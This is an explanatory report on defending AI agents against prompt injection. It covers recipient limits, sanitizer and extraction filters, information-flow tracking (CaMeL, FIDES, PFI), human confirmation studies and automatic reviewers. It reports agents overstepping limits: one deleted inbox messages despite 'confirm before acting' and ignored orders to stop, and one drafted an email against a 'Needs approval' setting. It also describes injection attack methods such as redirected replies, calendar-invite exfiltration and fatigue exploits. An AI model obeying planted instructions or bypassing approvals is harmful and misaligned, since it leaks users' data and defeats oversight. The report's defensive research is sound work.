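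**Drafts only** means withholding `send_email` from the agent. The user should check each draft's recipients as well as its text, because a planted instruction could put the attacker's address in the blind-copy field of an otherwise good reply.

**Replying only to the sender** makes anyone who emails the user a permitted recipient, so it may be less strict than a list of approved recipients. If an attacker writes "please reply with your latest password-reset message", the agent can send it without breaking the rule. This limit protects privacy only if the agent can read only that conversation while writing the reply. The software must also choose the address itself, because a sender can specify a different address for replies.

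A list of **approved recipients** prevents that theft, since the attacker isn't on it. A Progent rule on `recipient` can enforce the list. But if the list is the user's address book and the agent can add contacts, a planted instruction can make the agent add the attacker first. An attacker can also profit from a message that goes to an approved recipient and leaks no private data. For example, the attacker might email a forged invoice, which the agent forwards to the user's accountant, who pays it because it came from the user.

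**Approved domains** save the user from listing everyone at the user's accounting firm. They work badly for customers with free webmail addresses, because approving `gmail.com` would approve anyone with a Gmail account. A company's own domain may also include a mailing list that forwards messages to people outside the company.

**Checks on content and attachments** examine what the agent sends but let it write to anyone. Software can search for card numbers or reset codes, but an attacker can tell the agent to write the digits as words. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a system permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

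A language model can check tool calls more flexibly. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a model called the Minimizer. It sees the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed call's arguments, and removes private information the task doesn't need before passing the call on. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Minimizer cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 18.2%, helping mainly against attempts to steal data. It also sometimes removed details the task required, so benign utility fell from 83.0% to 70.0%.

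None of the five limits handles all three tasks well, but a combination can. The agent could send messages to approved recipients by itself and save messages to anyone else as drafts. The accountant and regular customers would then get their messages at once, while the message to the new contact would wait for the user. If most of the user's mail goes to the same people, few messages would have to wait.

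### Cleaning what the agent reads

Filters on what an agent reads are meant to remove an attacker's instructions before the agent sees them. A list of approved senders is enough for an agent that handles only colleagues' mail, but a customer-service agent has to read mail from strangers.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a second filter, the Sanitizer, for text written by strangers. After each tool call, a separate model receives the user's task, the call's arguments and the tool's result. It rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent sees only the rewritten version.

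On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%. Benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%, but utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 69.2%, because planted text no longer diverted the agent. Adding the Minimizer lowered benign utility further, to 58.4%, and could not improve the attack success rate, which was already 0%.

The researchers also examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer had removed necessary text in only two. In the other seven, it had kept the necessary text and the agent had made mistakes, so the Sanitizer itself may reduce task completion by less than nine points.

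The Sanitizer did much worse against stronger attacks. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried three kinds of attack in turn, moving to the next only when the previous one failed:

1. AgentDojo's standard attacks never succeeded.
2. Instructions disguised as harmless technical data, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack as a decoy, succeeded in 12.5% of cases.
3. A model that knew about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%.

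In total, 30% of the attacks succeeded. A competing filter, PromptArmor, let through 75.5%.

Filters that rely on a model's judgment generally have this weakness, because they have to read the attacker's text too. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a larger study described by Willison, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, revised their attacks until they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. A Sanitizer can stop many attacks with little overhead, but it isn't a good reason to loosen the limits on sending.

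### Extracting only the needed data

Tools often return far more than the agent needs. An agent that wants Dana's email address may receive her whole contact record, including a free-text comment field where someone has planted an instruction. The filter in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) passes on only the address.

Before each tool call, the ParseData module prompts a model to specify the expected data, its format and any limits on its values. For example, a date should look like `YYYY-MM-DD`, and an age should be between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that meets these requirements. A sentence telling the agent to forward the inbox doesn't fit the format of a date, so it should not get through.

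To summarise an email, an agent needs the whole text. A module called CheckTool first shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent. If it does, the software can reject the text or have the model remove the part that caused the call.

The table shows the two modules together, with ParseData first, against the strongest of three AgentDojo attacks.

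| Model | Benign utility without filter | Benign utility with filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The filter stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Much of that loss came from CheckTool, which often misclassified ordinary data as something that would trigger a tool and removed it. With ParseData alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks. When ParseData also received the whole conversation, Qwen3-32B completed 72.2%, and the average attack success rate was still below 1%. The same change made Llama 3.1 70B perform worse, apparently because it handled the longer text poorly.

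CheckTool also conflicts with some legitimate requests. If the user says "do what the plumber's email asks", the email is supposed to trigger a tool call, but the filter would treat the plumber's request as an attack.

Extraction does not stop false data that is in the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John. The agent looks up his address and finds a planted line giving it as `hacker@gmail.com`. ParseData accepts this because it is formatted as an email address, so the payment goes to the attacker. To catch this, the software has to track where the address came from.

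### Other ways for data to leave

Suppose the email agent can send only to the accountant, but it also manages the user's calendar. An attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to create an event, invite the attacker and put the reset code in the description. The calendar service then delivers the code in an invitation.

Shared documents can leak data in a similar way. The agent could give the attacker access to a file, or paste the code into a document the attacker can already open. Web requests can also leak data, as the `get_webpage` attacks showed. So can an answer on the user's screen, if it contains a link with private text in its address. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building these protections into the company's agent software, therefore suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

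Developers can restrict each of these outgoing channels separately. They could limit calendar invitations to approved guests, and Meta suggests that an AI travel agent should open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. But developers have to find every channel, and a list of approved guests applies regardless of what an invitation contains, so it blocks a harmless invitation to a new customer as well as one containing the stolen reset code.

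### Information-flow tracking

In information-flow tracking, software labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks them before every tool call to decide whether to allow it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.

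When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, only people who could read both may read the result:

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. Before the agent sends a message *m*, the software checks that

recipients ⊆ readers(*m*).

The secrecy rule limits what an attacker can steal. A separate integrity rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when no untrusted data has influenced them, so planted text cannot trigger them.

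Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send a reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out automatically. A list of approved recipients would not have made this distinction, because Marco is a colleague and would probably be on it.

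In Microsoft's other example, an attacker posts a request in a public code repository asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both might copy the private information into a public comment. With tracking, the software marks the agent's context as untrusted when the agent reads the public request, and as private when it opens the private repository. The software then blocks the agent from posting publicly.

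This resembles the Rule of Two, except that the labels record what the agent has read in a session rather than everything it could read. If the agent never opens a private repository, it can finish the session without the supervision that the Rule of Two would require.

The labels have to be right, though. Microsoft's connection to GitHub labels private repositories as trusted, which is a reasonable default but wrong if an employee has pasted in text from a stranger.

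A bigger difficulty is that software usually can't determine which of the sentences a language model read influenced its output, so it has to treat the output as influenced by all of them. After the email agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes is untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added tracking and these checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, its benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 84.3% to 41.9%, averaged over the four settings. In the Slack setting, it fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

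CaMeL, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity all reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the original system uses a planner model that reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't send instructions back to the planner.

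Suppose the user asks the email agent to forward the boiler company's latest invoice to the accountant. The planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest email from the boiler company.
2. Look up the accountant's address in the contacts.
3. Send the email to that address.

A planted instruction in the invoice can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads the invoice. This protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, such as an address taken from the email.

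CaMeL attaches two tags to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". For example, it could deny a call that uses an address from a stranger's email but allow one that uses an address from the user's contacts.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues list CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, 53.6% benign utility and a 0% attack success rate, which they could not fully reproduce. Their own undefended agent completed 83.0% of tasks, so CaMeL probably lowers utility by about 30 points, though a comparison between separate experiments is rough. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent. On attacked tasks in the banking and Slack settings, it took 8,417 seconds, compared with 3,348 for their filters.

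This design is poorly suited to requests like "do what the plumber's email asks", because the planner never sees the email's content and so can't base its actions on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove in advance where a program's data can go.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to let the planner see as much as it safely can. When a tool returns data, FIDES shows the planner the trusted parts and replaces each untrusted part with a variable, a name that stands for the hidden text. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text.

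For example, a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planner calls `read_emails`. The software stores the text and returns the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise `#read_emails_0`. The software stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`.
3. The planner calls `send_message` with the colleague's name and `#query_llm_0`.

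A planted instruction can't redirect the message, because the user supplied the colleague's name and the planner has read no untrusted text. It can still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of a stranger's email.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. The software forces the answer into that form, so the attacker can influence one bit of what the planner sees. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the meeting's details into another variable and passes that to the calendar. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but not choose a different action. (The version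 of FIDES that the researchers tested did not include these restricted answers.)

The table compares benign utility with GPT-4o.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with tracking and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

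FIDES recovers only about eight of the 42 points that simple tracking loses. Most of its remaining loss comes from the variables, not the checks. With the checks turned off, FIDES averaged 60.6%, 24 points below the ordinary agent, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when necessary. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it acts, handled variables much better and, with the checks off, came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loss from variables is probably smaller now.

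Even with a better model, the checks would make some tasks fail. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment, as the policy requires.

With the checks on, no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. They did not count attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, or Slack messages that the policy allowed. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator would not know which types of data future attacks will use and would have to label more data as untrusted, which would block more ordinary tasks.

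Tracking also misses information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. If the agent messages Dana only when a secret file contains "yes", an observer who sees whether the message was sent can infer whether the file contains "yes" without reading it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly all outside communication after the agent reads anything secret.

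In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent also has an experimental version, but it doesn't yet cover all of the agent's tools.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

PFI, the system in Kim, Choi and Lee's *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), also hides untrusted text behind names such as `#DATA0`. It has a trusted agent with the user's full powers and an untrusted agent that reads the hidden text. The untrusted agent has its own access token, which might let it search the web but not open the user's private files, so it can do little even if planted text takes it over completely.

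PFI differs most from CaMeL in how it handles untrusted data that reaches a powerful tool. It shows the user the data, its source and the agent's proposed action, and asks for approval. For example, if the agent tries to email Alice a summary of a web article, the user sees the summary and the website it came from, and can refuse if the summary contains a phishing link. PFI applies the same check to the agent's final answer, since a phishing link there can also harm the user.

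This gives PFI a way to handle the plumber's email. The trusted agent can ask the user for permission to treat the email's text as instructions. If the user agrees, the software adds the text to the trusted agent's context. The user takes on the risk, but only for one piece of text that they had a chance to read first.

With GPT-4o on a modified version of AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 81.4% of tasks, but only 12.4% while resisting every attack tested. PFI completed 61.9%, and no attack succeeded. It took 63% longer to run and used 91% more text. As with FIDES, much of the lost usefulness came from the models' trouble with hidden data. In a sample of 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed, about three-quarters of PFI's failures involved invalid names or badly formed questions to the untrusted agent.

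PFI averaged 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Users can choose to trust a source once, always or never, which reduces later alerts. But always trusting a source is risky if strangers can write to it, as they can to an inbox.

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever it raised an alert, because the user might refuse. PFI raised more than one alert per task, so many of the ordinary tasks it completed must have needed the user's approval. The results therefore seem to hold only if the user always approves harmless requests and refuses harmful ones.

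## Confirmation by the user

PFI, Progent and ChatGPT Wallet leave their hardest decisions to the user. Their protection therefore depends on how well users decide, and several studies from this year suggest that people decide badly when prompted often.

A confirmation step works only if software makes the agent wait for the user's approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case without this safeguard. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

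### Four patterns

Zhu and colleagues found four patterns in the products of late 2025.

| When the software asks | Example | What gets through without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | Claude, connected to a user's own tools, shows each function and its arguments | Nothing |
| Before risky calls only | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before using the network | Harmful calls that the software classes as low-risk |
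| Once, at connection | ChatGPT or Claude, connected to Gmail or Slack | Every later call within the permissions granted |
| Never | Agents that people build with their own tools | Everything the tools allow |

A single product can follow several patterns, and the user can't always tell which one applies. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, never asked, even before opening Gmail. In Claude, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

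Products are also moving away from asking users to approve every action. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace these requests as the default in most Claude apps.

### What a person needs to see

To judge a tool call, a person needs to know what it will do, who will receive the data or money, how much is involved and whether anyone can undo it. Confirmation prompts often show a command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. One example is a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

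scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk. But 64.7% approved `npm run analyze`, although a log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address.

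A better confirmation prompt helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the main example, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

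Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

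Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from stating the effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", is less certain. The difference was 10 decisions out of 120, and after statistical adjustment the data are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more.

Something other than the agent also has to describe what an action will do, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as routine. Hossain and colleagues use separate software that records every call and tracks which files came from which. In their tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so it would not have warned the user about the rest.

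Few prompts show whether an action can be undone, though people seem to care about this a good deal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. A prompt could show whether a backup exists or, for a purchase, whether the shop accepts returns.

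### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review a coding agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, not what they were being evaluated on.

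Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

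| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people check every command as well as auto mode would have added very little. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

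Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that makes people approve prompts without reading them. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, though, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

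Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. It gives no matching figures for harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. Still, the finding about people is believable. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

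### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. People may well stop more than 13.6% when the code is their own.

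The test should also have been easier than real use. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, while a dangerous command in real use may look as harmless as `npm run analyze`.

The other experiments found much higher rates:

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
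| Yan, asking about every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% |

The participants and requests also differed, so the table can't isolate a cause. But when every second or third request is bad, people soon learn to look for bad ones. Players of the game even had a warning beforehand. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, and in that respect Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the four.

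Some evidence also comes from real projects. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users did have something at stake, but they had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the flagged sessions aren't a representative sample of all sessions.

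People who approve commands all day probably miss most of the rare bad ones. The 13.6% figure comes from one test and may be far off for a developer working on a database that matters to them.

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review the prompts, because even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe.

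Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command for a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.) In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

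A broad rule is worse than a careless click because it also approves every later command. The use of such rules is the strongest evidence so far that irritating limits push users towards looser arrangements. The damage reports also support this. In 80 of the 290, the user had approved everything in advance, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These cases don't show how risky advance approval is, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

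Some users skip confirmation because they trust the agent, not because they are tired of approving its actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Some experienced users have presumably learned that the agent is reliable at their kind of work.

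In the survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people rarely notice their own habits. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a plausible reason: the user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and foreseeing where it might lead.

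### Do people judge plans better?

Before a long task, Claude Code can present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Users may review a plan more carefully than a permission prompt, because they see the plan once, in ordinary language, while they are thinking about the task. Permission prompts interrupt them while they are doing something else, and they may already have seen dozens that day.

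But the same numbers would appear if plans needed more changes. A user might reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does things in an awkward order. These flaws aren't dangerous, and rejecting a plan over them doesn't show that the user would have noticed a dangerous step. Suppose 38 of every 100 plans need a change of this kind and another contains a hidden theft. A user who rejects the 38 and misses the theft has a high rejection rate but hasn't prevented any harm.

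Someone would have to repeat the 1,053-tester experiment with plans, hiding one dangerous step in each, to learn how often people catch the danger. Anthropic reports no such test. Until then, the 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but only weakly suggests that they find dangers in them.

Salerno and colleagues add that many products don't let the user indicate whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. A user who refuses `delete_file` may want the agent to keep that file, or to stop deleting things altogether. If the agent interprets the refusal narrowly, it may try another way to get the same result.

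### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times and 10 of the commands are dangerous. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, an average of about 8.6 of the 10 get through. At the 5% catch rate from late in a session, the average rises to 9.5.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds when the description was short. At that rate, the 10,000 prompts would take about 45 hours, or about 33 hours for each dangerous command stopped. Users who click faster would presumably catch fewer of these commands.

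Now suppose the software asks about only 200 of the 10,000 commands, and those 200 include eight of the dangerous ones. Two run without any question. If people, now less tired, catch half of the eight, another four get through, so the total is six instead of between eight and nine. In general, the number of dangerous actions that get through is

*D* × (1 − *s* × *c*),

where *D* is the number of dangerous actions, *s* is the share of them that the software asks about, and *c* is the share of those that people catch. Asking about everything makes *s* equal to 1 but lowers *c*. In this example, asking about 200 commands is at least as safe as asking about all 10,000 if people catch 17% or more of the dangerous ones they see.

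Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 coding actions. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of all actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan states, so it illustrates the argument but does not confirm it.

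In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit fatigue by placing 50 harmless requests before a malicious one. If the software asked about most routine actions, the malicious request then passed 40% of the time. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Ways to ask less often

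An approval threshold lets small actions through and stops large ones until a person approves them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Approval threshold* that it needs something to measure, a limit and a named person to ask. In his advertising example, an agent that may spend up to $20,000 per transaction without approval proposes a $25,000 television purchase, and a person approves it on condition that the seller reports weekly. Thresholds suit money because software can compare amounts reliably, but like spending caps, they should also cover the running total.

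Most other actions have no such number, so somebody has to decide which of them are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the roles users can take, lists this as an unsolved problem. Yan's experiment suggests that even well-chosen questions may not be enough. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

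| Who decided what to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the software asked about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participants, with their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model correctly asked for confirmation of all seven unrequested actions and did not ask about eight harmless ones. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a user may be glad of an unrequested call to the airport. But participants who wrote their own rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take.

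Those participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busier. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran under these rules when prompted. Yan proposes that the software suggest narrower rules that settle some decisions in advance, such as allowing messages to one person whom the user has approved repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues would be wary of learning from approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A suggested rule should therefore take effect only after the user agrees to it.

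The user can also approve a whole plan or, as in ChatGPT Wallet, a whole basket. The user then makes one decision instead of many and sees the total and all the recipients together. A basket works well because the shop can charge only for what is in it. A plan protects the user only if software prevents the agent from departing from it. Otherwise, the agent could read a planted instruction after the approval and do something else. A plan made before the agent opens the plumber's email also can't list what the plumber asks for in it.

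Software can also ask only when an agent needs wider permissions. This greatly reduces the number of questions in some systems. Only 6% of Progent's updates expanded permissions, and MiniScope's simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests. But each answer covers more. A user who approves `send_email` for a task doesn't see the emails, and may forget the permission exists. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, didn't let users withdraw access to a folder within a session once they had granted it.

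Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions. The email agent could hold each message in a list for five minutes, and the user could cancel any of them. The user wouldn't have to approve ordinary messages. But silence counts as approval, so a message sent at three in the morning gets no review. Yan did not test the idea, and it would not stop a leak that the user notices after the five minutes are up.

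A second person is the human version of Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%,

and seven or eight of the ten dangerous commands still get through. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because both people get tired and each may count on the other. A second approver is worth more when they see few requests, have no stake in finishing the task quickly and can check facts that the first person can't, such as whether the supplier really changed its bank account.

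### Rare, large and irreversible actions

Most of the evidence against confirmation concerns users who receive many requests. A developer's agent may ask for confirmation a hundred times a day, while a shopping agent that has to ask before spending more than $500 may do so twice a year. Nobody has measured how well people judge such rare requests about their own money, but there is no reason to expect the requests to cause fatigue.

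The user also knows things that no rule or reviewer can check. For example, software can check that a $3,000 transfer is within the limit and that the recipient's name is on the invoice, but only the user knows that they never hired the builder who sent the invoice.

Confirmation is more useful for larger payments. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong and the user catches half of the errors. Asking about a $3,000 transfer then saves 0.5 × 0.001 × $3,000 = $1.50 on average, which most people would think worth half a minute. Asking about a $38 filter saves about two cents, and even less if the shop accepts returns, so confirmation is most valuable when the money or data can't be recovered.

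Anthropic provides the strongest evidence against routine confirmation prompts, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advertising protocol in Rijo's example makes human review hard to switch off for campaigns involving housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals.

Even the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested let through 24% of the forbidden requests. If one mistake would be ruinous, a user can go further and perform the action themselves. Some practitioners already do. One told Salerno and colleagues that if an agent had a good reason to delete something, he or she would rather do the deleting. This in effect withholds the tool, since the agent can only recommend the deletion.

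## Automatic review of each action

A person can carefully judge two payment requests a year. But a coding agent may propose thousands of actions in a week, and people who check them all miss most of the dangerous ones. A reviewer model is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, and unlike a fixed rule, it can consider what the user asked for.

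The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which may not be clear from the action alone. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. This is acceptable while the agent has delegated authority and forbidden once someone revokes it, even though the tool call is identical.

Anthropic has published the design and error rates of one such reviewer, Claude Code's auto mode. It launched in March as a research preview for teams, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). In October, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

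### Three tiers and two checks

Auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions, which it sorts into three tiers:

1. Safe tools run without review. They can only read or search, or the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of every file.
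3. The reviewer model checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

Auto mode suspends a user's broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review. The software restores them when the user switches to another mode. The user's bans still apply in auto mode, and so do rules that require asking the user before a particular tool runs, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

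In the third tier, the reviewer first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, it reads the same text again, this time with instructions to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the reasoning step rarely runs.

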